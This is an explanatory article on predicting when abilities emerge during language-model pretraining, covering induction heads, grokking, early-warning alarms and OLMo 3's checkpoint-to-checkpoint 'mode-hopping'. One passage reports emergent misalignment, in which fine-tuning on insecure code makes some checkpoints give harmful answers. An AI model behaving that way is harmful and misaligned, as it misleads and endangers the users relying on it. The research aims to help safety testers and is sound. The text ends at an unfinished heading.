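In practice, a developer usually trains one model per size. One developer might see scores of 5, 5, 5, 90 and 90 and conclude that the ability appears at size 4. Another, using the same recipe, might see 5, 90, 90, 90 and 90 and put the threshold at size 2. If the success rates in the table are the true chances, a developer has a 57 per cent chance of seeing a single clean jump, most often at size 3 or 4. The developer also has a 41 per cent chance of seeing the score drop from 90 to 5 at least once between one size and the next, which might look like inverse scaling. Larger models are more likely to succeed, but where the threshold appears depends partly on chance.

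Real thresholds can also exist. In the addition task, no model with two layers did well on the longer sums, but some with three did, so three layers seem to be the minimum. Success became common only at larger sizes, so someone who trained one model per size would probably have put the minimum too high.

Chance may also help explain why surveys of many models find few jumps. According to Berti and colleagues, Sun and Wang (2025) analysed 1,186 models on six benchmarks and 4,569 on six others and found no sharp transition with size on any benchmark. A trend fitted to thousands of models would look smooth even if each model had learned the ability suddenly. The models also had different training data, which would make any common threshold harder to see.

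The most useful forecast for a single expensive run would give both the probability that the model will learn the task, such as 70 per cent, and the score it would get if it did. Estimating that probability requires repeating small runs and then extrapolating their success rate to the large one.

### Fine-tuning weaker models to see a jump early

Snell and colleagues tried to forecast the location of a bend using only models that hadn't reached it. They worked with checkpoints of OpenLLaMA models with 3, 7 and 13 billion parameters. When they fine-tuned the checkpoints on a task, scores began to improve at a higher loss, so weaker models could do the task. The more examples they used for fine-tuning, the earlier the improvement began. Their method turns this shift into a forecast:

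1. Take checkpoints that score at chance when the prompt contains only a few solved examples.
2. Fine-tune copies of each checkpoint on different numbers of examples, down to a few hundred.
3. For each number of examples, find the loss at which scores leave chance level.
4. Fit a curve to these thresholds and extend it down to the handful of examples in an ordinary prompt.

In practice a single fit covers the last two steps. With L for pretraining loss and D for the number of fine-tuning examples, the formulas are

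score = B + A × max(T(D) − L, 0)

T(D) = k(log D)^α + C

where T(D) is the threshold, B is the flat score before it, A is the slope after it, and k, α and C are constants. To take an invented case, thresholds of 2.4 with 10,000 examples, 2.2 with 1,000 and 2.05 with 100 might point to a threshold of about 1.95 for a prompt with five examples.

Snell and colleagues fitted the curve to checkpoints of the 3-billion-parameter model and used the two larger models to find the true thresholds. They counted a forecast as successful if it was within 0.1 of the true loss. They then left out the later checkpoints to see how far ahead the method would work:

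| Benchmark | Error with all 3B checkpoints | Furthest successful forecast, in training compute |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 0.041 | 4.3 times |
| GSM8K | 0.022 | 3.9 times |
| CoLA (judging whether sentences are grammatical) | 0.064 | 2.3 times |
| CommonsenseQA | 0.003 | 1.9 times |

These forecasts extend much less far than OpenAI's forecast of GPT-4's coding scores, which covered a factor of 1,000. But OpenAI used problems that its small models could already sometimes solve, while Snell and colleagues started from models at or very near chance, where ordinary extrapolation has no trend to extend.

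The method is also sensitive to small changes in its data. On CommonsenseQA, leaving out only the last checkpoint raised the error from 0.003 to 0.985, far outside the range for success. The researchers had drawn two random samples of fine-tuning examples at each size. On the same benchmark, using only the first sample gave an error of 1.557 and using only the second gave 0.035, so a laboratory that ran the experiment once could have got either result.

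In a second test, the method correctly predicted which of two training datasets would produce the ability earlier. That prediction is enough for a developer choosing between them. The test compared OpenLLaMA's first and second versions, which differ mainly in their data. Measuring loss on the same text for both, Snell and colleagues predicted MMLU loss thresholds of 2.254 for the first version and 2.311 for the second. The true values were 2.226 and 2.318.

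Snell and colleagues also made a forecast that nobody has been able to check. The largest Llama 2 model, with 70 billion parameters, solved only 0.16 per cent of the problems in APPS, a set of difficult programming problems. They predicted that scores would start to rise at around 325 billion parameters, with a likely range of 250 to 500 billion, if Meta trained a larger model on the same data. The predicted threshold was a loss only about 0.14 below that of the 70-billion-parameter model, but reaching it would take 4.6 times as many parameters. At this scale, an error of 0.1 in the loss, which would count as a success in their tests, could greatly change the predicted size.

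All of these forecasts concern a base model answering from a prompt. A finished model also goes through post-training, which may bring out an ability earlier, as fine-tuning did in the experiments. A chance-level score from a base checkpoint is therefore weak evidence that the finished model will lack the ability. Snell and colleagues don't know whether fine-tuning helps the model learn something new faster or brings out what it has already learned. The shift does seem to require changing the weights, because adding more solved examples to the prompt, up to five, barely moved the threshold on MMLU.

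The method also can't predict whether a particular run will be lucky. The OpenLLaMA models provide only one run per size, so even the "true" thresholds might have been different with other seeds. Forecasting an individual run's timing requires measurements from inside that run. Howe used such measurements to predict when each of his tiny models would learn to continue a repeated sequence.

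## Induction heads and grokking: seeing a transition before it happens

The ability Howe forecast depends on induction heads, components that let a language model continue a sequence that appeared earlier in the same text. Researchers understand their formation better than any other abrupt change in language-model training. They know what the components do, roughly when they form and which forms first, so they can look for that one before the model's answers change.

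### Copying in two steps

A transformer, the standard design for language models, keeps a list of numbers for every token in the text, and each layer adds information to those lists. Attention heads move information between tokens. For each token, a head divides its attention, a set of weights that add up to 1, among that token and the ones before it. It copies information from them in proportion to the weights.

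Suppose the text so far is "blue 7 green 4 blue". Two heads in different layers lead the model to predict 7:

1. A previous-token head, in an earlier layer, puts its attention on the token just before each one. It adds to the list for 7 the information that "blue" came before it, and to the list for 4 the information that "green" did.
2. An induction head, in a later layer, compares the current token, "blue", with this added information. The match is at 7, so the head puts its attention there and raises the probability of 7 as the next token.

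The same two steps work for any pair of tokens, even pairs that never appeared together in training. They normally require at least two layers, because the induction head uses the previous-token head's output from an earlier layer.

To find induction heads, researchers give the model a random sequence twice in a row. For each token in the second copy, they measure how much attention a head puts on the token that came right after it in the first copy. The average is the head's prefix-matching score, which is close to 0 for most heads and close to 1 for a strong induction head.

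### The bump in the loss curve

In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) followed 34 transformers through training at Anthropic. They used "in-context learning" to mean how much a model gains from the earlier text in a passage. They measured it by how much lower the loss was on the 500th token than on the 50th, since the model has far more text to draw on by the 500th.

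Early in training this difference was less than 0.15. Between about 2.5 and 5 billion tokens it rose to about 0.4, and it stayed there for the rest of the run. A difference of 0.4 means that the model gives the right token about 1.5 times as much probability at position 500 as at position 50, on a geometric average. Models of very different sizes ended with about the same difference, except the one-layer model, whose difference never rose much.

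Induction heads formed in the same window, and the training loss showed a small bump. The loss normally falls more and more slowly, and this was the only stretch where the fall sped up. The change must have affected a lot of text to be visible in an average over so many tokens. Olsson and colleagues note that learning arithmetic, for example, would barely show in the loss.

The transition also introduced a new kind of mistake. On the first paragraph of *Harry Potter*, the models got better at predicting the end of "Dursleys" once the name had appeared. But they got worse at predicting "Potter" in "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed both earlier uses of "Mrs" and the models now predicted it again.

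The coincidence in timing doesn't prove that induction heads caused the improvement, so the researchers altered the architecture. Attention works by matching the current token against a "key" for each earlier token. In the altered models, each head could blend a token's key with the key of the token before it:

new key = s × (own key) + (1 − s) × (previous token's key)

Training sets s, which lies between 0 and 1. The blend replaces the previous-token head that induction would otherwise need, so a single layer is enough. With the blend, one-layer models learned from context, and deeper models did so earlier in training. Olsson and colleagues also removed heads from small attention-only models and found that almost all of the in-context learning came from induction heads.

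The evidence for large models is weaker because it includes no removal experiments and only about 15 checkpoints per run, so other mechanisms that need two layers could have formed at the same time as induction heads. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) distinguishes induction heads from "function vector heads", which seem to matter more when a model learns a task from solved examples.

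Baherwani and colleagues give more direct evidence from ordinary pretraining runs. They took the last Pythia checkpoint that failed a copying task and the first that succeeded, and ran the earlier one with the later one's attention weights in the 16 heads that mattered most. This recovered most of the performance, so the earlier checkpoint could already use the right information and mainly lacked the attention patterns to find it.

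A jump in behaviour can also come from parts of a model that change slowly. In *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024), a study of a controlled copying task, accuracy stayed at about 50 per cent and then rose suddenly to 99.99 per cent as induction circuits formed. According to the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), many of the heads in that study developed gradually, and their combined effect produced the sharp change. Measurements of the heads might therefore show progress while accuracy is still flat.

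### Grokking: a long wait for the right answers

The clearest example of hidden progress comes from models trained on modular arithmetic, which keeps only the remainder after division. On a 12-hour clock, for example, five hours after 9 o'clock is 2 o'clock. Power, Burda and colleagues (*Grokking*, 2022) trained small transformers at OpenAI on some of the entries in an operation's table and tested them on the rest.

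"Grokking: Generalization Beyond Overfitting on Small Algorithmic Datasets" describes a network trained on half the table for division modulo 97. Its accuracy on the training problems was nearly perfect in under 1,000 steps, but its accuracy on the unseen problems showed little sign of improvement until step 100,000 and took almost a million steps to reach the same level. The paper calls this delayed success grokking. The loss on the unseen problems rose between about step 100 and step 100,000, so anyone relying on it would have concluded that the model was getting worse.

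The wait depended heavily on the amount of data. For one operation, when the training set held 25 to 30 per cent of the table, removing one percentage point lengthened the median wait by 40 to 50 per cent. Weight decay, a setting that shrinks the weights slightly at every step, more than halved the data needed compared with most other changes Power and colleagues tried. But for some operations, such as x³ + xy² + y, the models did not succeed on unseen problems within the training limit, even with 95 per cent of the table. A flat test score therefore did not show whether a model would go on to succeed.

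Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out what one such model was learning. They trained a one-layer transformer to add numbers modulo 113, using 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible sums. The finished model treats numbers as positions on a circle. On the clock, 9 is at 270 degrees and 5 at 150. Together they make 420 degrees, which is the same position as 60 degrees, or 2 o'clock. For the sum a + b, the model scores each possible answer c with terms of the form

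cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113)

Each term reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the right answer. The model uses five values of k, called key frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. It needs several because one alone barely separates some wrong answers from the right one. At k = 14, an answer 8 too high scores 0.998, but at k = 35 it scores −0.99.

Knowing the algorithm let the researchers define two measures of progress. Restricted loss is the test loss when they keep only the key frequencies in the model's output, and it falls as the circular method develops. Excluded loss is the loss on the training problems when they remove those frequencies. It rises as the model stops relying on memorised answers. The measures divide training into three phases:

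| Phase | Epochs | Test loss | Restricted loss | Excluded loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0 to 1,400 | High | High | Falls |
| Circuit formation | 1,400 to 9,400 | Flat | Starts to fall | Rises |
| Cleanup | 9,400 to 14,000 | Drops suddenly | Keeps falling | Levels off |

The general method was forming for about 8,000 epochs (passes over the training data) before the test loss changed. The loss then dropped suddenly when weight decay removed what remained of the memorised solution.

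Researchers can use these measures to explain the transition but not to forecast it. Nanda and colleagues had to study the finished model to find the key frequencies, and they say they had no way to predict when the jump would come. Barez and colleagues find the same weakness in nearly all evidence of early warning, since researchers usually identify a mechanism after training and then trace it back through the checkpoints. They add that nobody has shown whether numerical results from grokking carry over to large-scale pretraining, which uses far more data and repeats it much less.

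Other researchers have looked for signals that don't require knowing the algorithm. *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry* (2026) uses the "commutator defect", which measures how much the order of training updates affects the result. Of 13 runs on SCAN, a task that turns written commands into sequences of actions, 12 grokked, and the signal rose beforehand in 11 of those. At the slowest learning rate, it rose 2.6 per cent of the way to grokking. But a signal that rose early in every run, whether or not the model grokked, would also precede every transition, and one run without grokking is too few to estimate the false alarm rate. *Distributional Spectral Diagnostics for Localizing Grokking Transitions* (2026) finds that lowering the alarm threshold gives earlier warnings but more false alarms.

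### Thirty models and one early component

Howe applied this stricter standard to induction heads. His 30 models were two-layer transformers that differed only in their seeds. They learned an artificial language in which each token depends on the one before it and some passages repeat. The distance between repeats varied, so the models couldn't succeed by copying from a fixed distance back.

He counted the ability as present once repetition lowered the loss by at least 2 in two consecutive tests. A drop of 2 means the right token became about 7.4 times as probable. The alarm went off when a head in the first layer put at least 10 per cent of its attention on the previous token.

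The attention-head alarm and one based on the training loss ranked the runs equally well (0.977), but the attention-head alarm gave a median warning of 975 steps, compared with 50 for the loss alarm. The attention-head warnings ranged from 825 to 1,125 steps. In at least one run the loss alarm came 25 steps too late, even though Howe had chosen its threshold with hindsight to get the best performance. Early, partial signs of copying in the models' behaviour were no help, with a correlation of −0.03.

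Howe used 15 of the runs to measure the variation in the number of steps between the alarm and the ability's appearance, then set a forecast interval meant to contain 90 per cent of results. For example, an alarm at step 5,400 would give a forecast of steps 6,225 to 6,525. In all 15 of the other runs, the ability appeared within its 300-step forecast interval. Across all 30 runs, the earliest and latest appearances were 1,750 steps apart, so no single 300-step interval could have covered them all.

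Howe then fixed the rule, published it and trained new models to test it. The ability appeared within the interval in all ten runs with a wider model and fewer repeated passages, and in nine of ten runs with a new version of the language.

### Runs in which the ability could not form

Howe also tested the rule on runs in which the ability never appeared, to check that it didn't simply raise an alarm every time. He trained ten models on the same language without repeated passages, so they had nothing to learn copying from, and five models with a single layer. The rule raised no alarms in these fifteen runs, or in six more runs without the ability that were included in the blind tests.

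But the ten models without repetition were an easy test. In that language, attention to the previous token is useful only for copying, so the previous-token head never formed. Howe designed a harder language in which the previous token also helps predict the next one. The head now formed whether or not the model could learn to copy, and the simple rule gave false alarms in all ten runs, some as early as step 650.

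Howe therefore required two signals at the same test, the previous-token head and some early sign of copying in the model's behaviour. Neither was reliable alone, but together they gave no false alarms in either language. In the harder language, the combined rule ranked ten runs in the right order and gave a median warning of 1,900 steps. Howe had chosen the combination before seeing the results, which makes its success more convincing.

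Across the whole project, the properly chosen alarms never went off falsely in 33 runs without the ability. That is encouraging, but even if all 33 had tested the same rule, a rule that raised false alarms in almost 9 per cent of such runs would still raise none about one time in 20. That rate could matter to a laboratory that would have to stop an expensive run.

In Howe's experiments on grokking, a forecaster that combined several measurements gave a median of 10,400 steps' warning on a handwritten-digit task while staying within his limit on false alarms. But it stopped working when he changed the training method to control the overall size of the weights. This change disrupted the measurements that had helped the forecaster avoid false alarms. A simpler measure of what the model had learned still gave between 4,400 and 16,400 steps' warning, but it was more likely to give a false alarm.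 On a set of modular-arithmetic runs, no forecaster could keep false alarms to 5 per cent.

### A fixed delay becomes a ratio

The delay of about 975 steps between the alarm and the ability also depended on the training settings. When Howe halved the learning rate, the delay became 2.27 times as long. Halving the batch size had almost the same effect.

A ratio held up better. Over 80 runs with different settings and languages, the alarm came at a median of 84.3 per cent of the time it took for the ability to appear, so the forecast became

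step when the ability appears ≈ 1.19 × step of the alarm

Howe found this pattern after seeing the data, so he tested it on five new runs with a different learning rate. He predicted that the ability would appear at 1.11 to 1.36 times the training step at which the alarm went off, and it did in all five.

The more general rule is much less precise. If the alarm comes at step 5,500, the forecast is that the ability will appear between steps 6,105 and 7,480, a range of 1,375 steps. In the original 30 runs, the ability appeared over a range of only 1,750 steps, so for those models the ratio would be of little use for predicting how the seed affects the timing. A developer would probably need several small runs with the intended settings to get a narrower interval.

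### Predicting the timing before training starts

Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, need no measurements from the run at all. They trained models with 50 to 350 million parameters and added public Pythia models of up to 7 billion. They then fitted a formula for the number of training updates before induction heads begin to form:

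U = e^13.26 / (B^0.37 × C^0.62)

B is the batch size in sequences, and C is the context size, the number of tokens in each sequence. For batches of 16 sequences of 1,024 tokens, the formula gives about 2,800 updates, or 46 million tokens. Doubling the batch size reduces the number of updates by 23 per cent but raises the number of tokens by 55 per cent, because each update uses twice as many. Model size made no significant difference.

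The predicted and observed numbers of tokens had a correlation of 0.986 across settings from 500 to 2 million tokens per update. Over such a wide range, even a correlation this high allows large errors in individual cases. Pythia used 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens per update, for which the formula gives about 0.8 billion tokens. Howe found no copying in Pythia at 1.07 billion tokens and strong copying at 2.1 billion. Part of the gap comes from the definitions, since Aoyama and colleagues count the heads as appearing when their rise begins.

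They also tested which data lead to induction heads by varying how often a token reappeared and how reliably it was followed by the same token as before. When 10 per cent of tokens were such reappearances, the heads formed if the earlier continuation recurred at least 30 per cent of the time. If it recurred only 10 per cent of the time, the heads never formed, however common the reappearances were. Reliability mattered more than twice as much as frequency, presumably because copying is a poor strategy if the copied token is usually wrong.

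In these experiments, induction heads formed after fewer updates when contexts were longer. However, in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) analysed a minimal copying task theoretically and found that the time needed grows with the square of the context length. Aoyama and colleagues suggest that a longer context makes the right token harder to find but also provides more tokens and more repetition per update. In ordinary text, the extra tokens and repetition seem to have the stronger effect.

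A developer can use the formula before training to predict roughly when the heads will form, but it gives the same prediction for every seed. Howe's alarm can distinguish between seeds, but only after most of the time before the heads form has passed. The formula may be enough for many purposes, because seeds had only a modest effect in both studies. Aoyama and colleagues repeated six of their settings with three seeds each and found little variation.

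This appears to conflict with Baherwani's Pythia runs, in which the same copying prompt became solvable at widely different times and larger models tended to learn it earlier. The results probably differ because the studies measured different things. A head can start to match repeated random tokens long before the model answers a particular prompt correctly, since the answer may also depend on how strongly other parts of the model favour a different token. Predicting when the head will form therefore doesn't necessarily predict when the model will learn every task that uses it.

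How early induction heads form is also a poor predictor of the final model's quality. When Aoyama and colleagues increased the batch size from 4 to 512, the heads formed after fewer and fewer updates until the timing levelled off. The final loss improved only up to a batch size of 64 and then got worse.

### From small models to large ones

Public checkpoints suggest that previous-token heads also form before induction heads in larger models. In Pythia models at 1.07 billion tokens, Howe found previous-token scores of 0.37, while the best induction score was 0.019. By the next checkpoint, the induction score was 0.93. An OLMo 2 model also had a previous-token head at 1 billion tokens but could not copy. The order was the same in all seven series of checkpoints he examined, from three model families.

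But they can't show whether the alarm predicts differences between seeds. Even the Pythia runs with ten seeds per size have no checkpoints between steps 512 and 1,000, when the induction heads form.

The warning could also be very short in a large run. If the ratio from Howe's small models held for Pythia, the warning would come about 0.3 billion tokens, or 160 steps, before the ability, in a run of 300 billion tokens. Because induction appears so early, even a warning that was long relative to the time before induction appears would be short compared with the whole run. An ability that appeared near the end might give developers more time, but no one has tested the ratio on such an ability.

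A bigger obstacle is that researchers don't have a known precursor for most abilities that worry safety testers, such as planning a cyberattack. Laboratories also lack comparison runs in which the ability can't form, so they can't estimate how often an alarm would be false. Howe suggests building a collection of such runs by removing the relevant training data or restricting the architecture. That would be feasible for small models, but it is hard to remove all the data that might support a broad ability.

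A correct forecast of when an ability will appear doesn't guarantee that the finished model will keep it. In the Pythia model with 70 million parameters, the best induction score had fallen from 0.93 to 0.36 by 67 billion tokens of training, long after the heads had formed. Larger models can also switch between behaviours late in pretraining, as OLMo 3 does.

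## OLMo 3: failure modes that change while loss and benchmarks stay steady

After 2.17 trillion tokens of pretraining, OLMo 3 32B got 81 per cent of the questions right on a simple arithmetic test. At 2.19 trillion tokens it got none right, and at 2.21 trillion it was back to 81.7 per cent. Its loss and scores on common benchmarks looked stable throughout. Wen and colleagues found this swing by testing saved checkpoints with prompts for which copying a surface pattern gives a different answer from doing the task. They call such reversals "mode-hopping". A developer who tested only one of these checkpoints could easily have misjudged the model.

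### Prompts with a tempting wrong answer

In the short form of the arithmetic prompt, subtracting gives 8 and continuing the sequence gives 4:

| Question | Answer in the prompt |
|---|---|
| 8 − 7 = ? | 1 |
| 1 + 1 = ? | 2 |
| 192 − 189 = ? | 3 |
| 68 − 60 = ? | (left for the model) |

In the real test, 32 solved examples come before each of the 494 questions, so the tempting answer is 33. Wen and colleagues averaged the results over four random selections of examples.

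They compared the probabilities the model gave to the correct answer and to the tempting one, rather than grading what it wrote. A model that chose at random would score about 50 per cent, so a score of zero means that it gave the pattern's answer the higher probability every time. The checkpoint at 2.19 trillion tokens could probably still subtract, since scores on ordinary mathematics problems held steady. The change was in whether it subtracted or followed the pattern when given this kind of prompt.

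The other tests in the set work in a similar way:

| What the prompt contains | Question | Tempting answer | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews with the labels "positive" and "negative" swapped | "a smile on your face" | Positive | Negative |
| Algebra problems whose answer is always 83 | −25 = −41 + a | 83 | 16 |
| Claims that are obviously true or obviously false | A day on Mercury lasts longer than a year there | False | True |
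| No examples | A bat and a ball cost $1.10, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. What does the ball cost? | $0.10 | $0.05 |
| About 90 facts about Hitler, none of which names him | Who is your doctor? | None | Theo Morell |

Scores swung on all of the tests. From 2 trillion tokens onward, OLMo 3 32B could name Hitler from the facts roughly 90 per cent of the time, but its accuracy on questions that depended on knowing who he was moved between 20 and 95 per cent at neighbouring checkpoints. These swings are less dramatic than they look, because the test has only five such questions, each asked 200 times, so a change on one question can move the score by 20 points.

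The swings also affected what checkpoints learned from further training. Fine-tuning a model on insecure code can make it give harmful answers on unrelated subjects, which researchers call emergent misalignment. Wen and colleagues fine-tuned many checkpoints on the same insecure code, and some became more likely to choose harmful answers while others became slightly less likely. A safety tester who tried this on a single checkpoint could have got the direction of the effect wrong.

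Wen and colleagues found similar swings in Apertus, an open model family with 8 billion and 70 billion parameter versions, so the swings aren't unique to one training run. They note that Apertus has only about 40 public checkpoints, compared with hundreds for OLMo 3. That makes it harder to see how long each swing lasted.

### Ruling out simpler causes

Noise alone doesn't explain the swings, because Wen and colleagues scored ten common datasets the same way, covering sentiment, topics, mathematics problems and general knowledge, and found steady scores throughout pretraining. The 81-point fall is also too large to blame on the number of questions, since the standard error is about 1.8 points with 494 questions and an accuracy of 81 per cent. A formatting fault once took an OLMo model's GSM8K score to zero, but comparing probabilities rules out that kind of fault on most of these tests. It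 could still affect the Hitler test and others like it, where the model writes its own answer.

The choice of metric can make steady progress look like a jump, as it does with some arithmetic scores, but it can't make it look like a collapse and a recovery. It could still exaggerate a small fluctuation. If the probability of the correct answer fell from just above that of the tempting answer to just below it on every question, accuracy would drop from 100 per cent to zero even though the model had hardly changed. Wen and colleagues therefore also plotted the difference between the two probabilities, and the swings remained.

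Another possibility is that the normal step-to-step fluctuations in the weights during training are enough to tip the model one way or the other. To test this, Wen and colleagues trained an OLMo 3 32B checkpoint for a single extra step on random pretraining documents. The probabilities barely moved, even with a learning rate of 10⁻², about 17 times the peak in the original run, so the model isn't that sensitive to a single step. But about 2,400 steps separate the checkpoints at 2.17 and 2.19 trillion tokens, and the experiment provides little evidence about whether many tiny changes add up over that span.

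Averaging the weights of several checkpoints often cancels out such fluctuations. Wen and colleagues merged five consecutive checkpoints at a time, and the swings on the arithmetic test and three similar tests got smaller but didn't go away. They take this as evidence against ordinary optimisation noise as the cause. The evidence is weak, because noise in the weights would also have shrunk without disappearing. Averaging five independent random errors leaves 1/√5, or about 45 per cent, of the typical error.

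Wen and colleagues propose that general methods compete for a model's limited capacity with shallow ones it learned early in training, and that the most recent data determines which the model uses. For instance, copying might rely on induction heads, while doing the task relies on other attention heads. They infer this competition from the models' answers and haven't identified the components involved in any particular swing.

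Wen and colleagues' best evidence comes from an experiment in which they continued pretraining an intermediate 32B checkpoint on three different selections of documents. With a random selection, the arithmetic score kept swinging. The model settled on the pattern when the documents came from stretches of the original run that had pushed it toward the pattern, and on doing the sums when they came from stretches that had pushed it toward doing the sums. This suggests that the swings have a cause that developers could control. Wen and colleagues call the experiment preliminary, and it covers only one test and one model.

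### Model size and the lack of a common mode

Larger models succeed more often, but their scores don't necessarily fluctuate less. One test asks how many times a letter appears in a word, after examples that all have the same answer. OLMo 3 7B scored near zero on it throughout pretraining, while the 32B model often counted correctly and then suddenly stopped. On the bat-and-ball question, the 7B model mostly kept giving the intuitive wrong answer, and the fluctuations appeared mainly in the 32B model, after a lot of training. A model must be capable of both answers before it can switch between them, so a small model's score can be steady because it always fails.

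Larger models also lose their advantage when Wen and colleagues compare models at equal training compute instead of equal token counts. A larger model uses more compute per token, so at equal compute it has trained on less text.

A checkpoint's mode on one test is usually a poor guide to its mode on another, although the term "mode-hopping" suggests that the whole checkpoint is in one mode. Wen and colleagues calculated how strongly scores on pairs of datasets correlated across checkpoints. The correlation was 0.43 for SST-2 and IMDB, two sets of film reviews with swapped labels. It was below 0.1 between sentiment and topic datasets, so a checkpoint's score on one is almost no help in predicting its score on the other. Only reworded versions of the same dataset correlated strongly. The average correlation was higher in larger models, but usually still low.

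A developer therefore can't use one of these tests to label a checkpoint as good or bad at generalising. Reworded versions do agree strongly, though, which shows that the swings are repeatable. If the swings came from chance in the choice of questions, rewording would have changed the result.

### The same phases in very different models

*Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (Michaelov, Levy and Bergen, 2025) gives a much more orderly picture of pretraining. It examines more than 1,400 checkpoints of models with between 14 million and 12 billion parameters, including transformers and two other designs, Mamba and RWKV. For tens of thousands of words in ordinary sentences, it compares the probability each checkpoint gave the word with three simple measures: the word's overall frequency, its similarity in meaning to the words before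 it, and its 5-gram probability, which depends on how often the word follows the previous four in a large body of text.

All the models went through the same three phases:

1. The model's predictions increasingly follow overall frequency, so it favours common words such as "the".
2. The influence of frequency falls and that of the 5-gram probability rises. After "the United States of", the model now favours "America".
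3. The influence of each measure changes more slowly and begins to level off.

The three measures explained up to 98 per cent of the variation in the models' log probabilities when the influence of frequency peaked, and at least half at almost every later checkpoint. Michaelov and colleagues also trained 18 small models of the three designs, using the same six seeds for each design. From step 80 onward, the predictions of any two of these models correlated at 0.93 or higher. There is less evidence for Mamba and RWKV than for transformers, since those models had under 170 million parameters and trained on only about 2 billion tokens.

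The two sets of findings are compatible because they concern different stretches of training and different kinds of text. The 18 small models went through the phases within 4,000 steps, while OLMo 3's collapse in arithmetic came after about 260,000 steps, long after a model would normally have reached the third phase. Wen and colleagues also chose prompts for which copying a pattern and understanding the text lead to different next words. In an ordinary sentence, both usually lead to the same word, so a model can switch between them without changing its prediction.

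The same reasoning explains why the average loss barely moves. Suppose a switch affects one token in 10,000 and lowers the right token's probability from 0.8 to 0.02. The loss on that token rises by 3.7, but the average rises by only 0.0004. The loss on individual tokens does change abruptly while the average changes smoothly. In *Characterizing Learning Curves During Language Model Pre-Training*, Chang, Tu and Bergen tracked a million tokens of unseen text through five pretraining runs and found that these sudden rises and falls were common and surprisingly similar from run to run.

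Neither the phases nor the swings help much in predicting final capability. Models with 14 million and 12 billion parameters go through the same phases but end up with very different abilities, so reaching the third phase shows little more than that training is normal. The swings distinguish between checkpoints, but they can reverse within 20 billion tokens.

### Telling a lasting change from noise

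Ordinary benchmark scores also fluctuate, though much less. In *Instability in Downstream Task Performance During LLM Pretraining*, Nishida, Isonuma and Oda (2025) followed seven models with 150 million to 13 billion parameters. Scores rose over the long run but kept going up and down in eight of nine task categories, all but translation. Larger models were no steadier than smaller ones. Over the last fifth of the 13B model's checkpoints, the standard deviation was 2.9 points for multiple-choice questions and 0.6 for the average of all categories.

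Nishida and colleagues also found that many individual answers kept switching between right and wrong late in training. On an ordinary benchmark, these switches largely cancel out. If 494 questions each had an independent 50 per cent chance of being right, the score would typically vary by only about 2 points from one checkpoint to the next. In the arithmetic test, every question has a similar tempting wrong answer, so the answers tend to switch together and the score can fall from 81 to zero. This probably explains much of the contrast between Wen's tests and the steady benchmarks. It also makes the 494 questions closer to one repeated observation of the model's preference than to 494 separate observations.

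To judge whether a difference in scores means anything, Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025), in *Signal and Noise*, compare it with the variation between neighbouring checkpoints. They define two quantities for each benchmark:

signal = (highest score − lowest score) / average score, over models trained with similar compute

noise = standard deviation / average score, over the last few checkpoints of one run

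Suppose several models score between 40 and 46 on a benchmark, with an average of 43. If one model's last five checkpoints score 42, 43, 44, 43 and 43, the standard deviation is 0.7 and the signal-to-noise ratio is about 8.5. If they instead score 39, 45, 43, 41 and 47, the standard deviation is 3.2 and the ratio is 1.9. A three-point lead is worth taking seriously in the first case but not in the second.

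Across benchmarks, this ratio correlated at 0.79 with how often small models ranked training datasets in the same order as larger ones. Signal or noise alone had little correlation with how often the rankings agreed. Heineman and colleagues also trained 20 models with 1 billion parameters, half with different starting weights and half with the data in a different order. Benchmarks that varied a lot between these runs also varied a lot between the last checkpoints of a single run. A developer who can do only one run can therefore estimate the noise from its checkpoints, but the final checkpoints may underestimate noise in the middle of training, when the learning rate is higher.

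Two remedies worked well in their experiments. The first was to measure the bits per byte of the correct answer instead of counting correct answers, which raised the ratio from 2.0 to 41.8 on MBPP, a set of programming problems. The second was to average the scores of recent checkpoints. At almost any point in training, these averages were better than a single checkpoint's score at predicting which of two models would score higher at the end.

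*Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) shows that a single checkpoint can be very misleading. The researchers tested whether training a model briefly on artificial text before pretraining improves it. In one comparison on BLiMP, a test of grammar, this seemed to add 2.93 points at step 10,000, but the average over six checkpoints was a loss of 0.28. Averaging over checkpoints reversed the apparent effect on BLiMP in half of the 12 comparisons, but it never reversed the effect on the average of other benchmarks.

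By Heineman's definition, all variation between neighbouring checkpoints is noise, including mode-hopping. *MaP* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2025) separates two sources of this variation. The measurement can be unreliable, so that testing the same weights again gives a different score, or the weights themselves can keep changing, so that the checkpoints really do differ, but only for a while. OLMo 3's zero seems to come from the second source. It accurately describes the checkpoint at 2.19 trillion tokens but poorly predicts the score at 2.21 trillion.

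A developer who sees a sudden change can retest the same checkpoint with new questions and new examples to check whether the change comes from the test, then test the checkpoints on either side to see whether it lasts. A change that appears in the retest but not in the neighbouring checkpoints is real but temporary. Only a change that lasts over many checkpoints is a reasonable basis for predicting the finished model.

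Smoothing helps predict what the finished model can do, but it can hide temporary changes. Wang and colleagues averaged the weights of four checkpoints at a time, and scores rose more consistently during training on 13 of 14 benchmarks. They treat a steadier rise as a sign of better measurement, which makes sense if ability grows steadily. But if a model sometimes gets worse at something, averaging makes the decline harder to see.

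Some of the steadiness in published curves also comes from the developers' choices. In *Raising Bars, Not Parameters* (2026), the team behind a small Hindi model kept benchmarks that rose smoothly during training and dropped noisy ones. The paper presents this as a way to find reliable tests, and it is, but it would also exclude a test that reveals real reversals. Ettinger and colleagues likewise enlarged or removed noisy tasks when they built OLMo 3's test suite. Widely spaced checkpoints also make curves look steadier. On the how-to benchmark in *How2Everything*, OLMo 3 32B improved at each of eight checkpoints, from 6.21 to 31.00, but the later ones were almost a trillion tokens apart. A swing lasting 20 billion tokens could have occurred dozens of times between them.

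### Whether the swings predict anything after post-training

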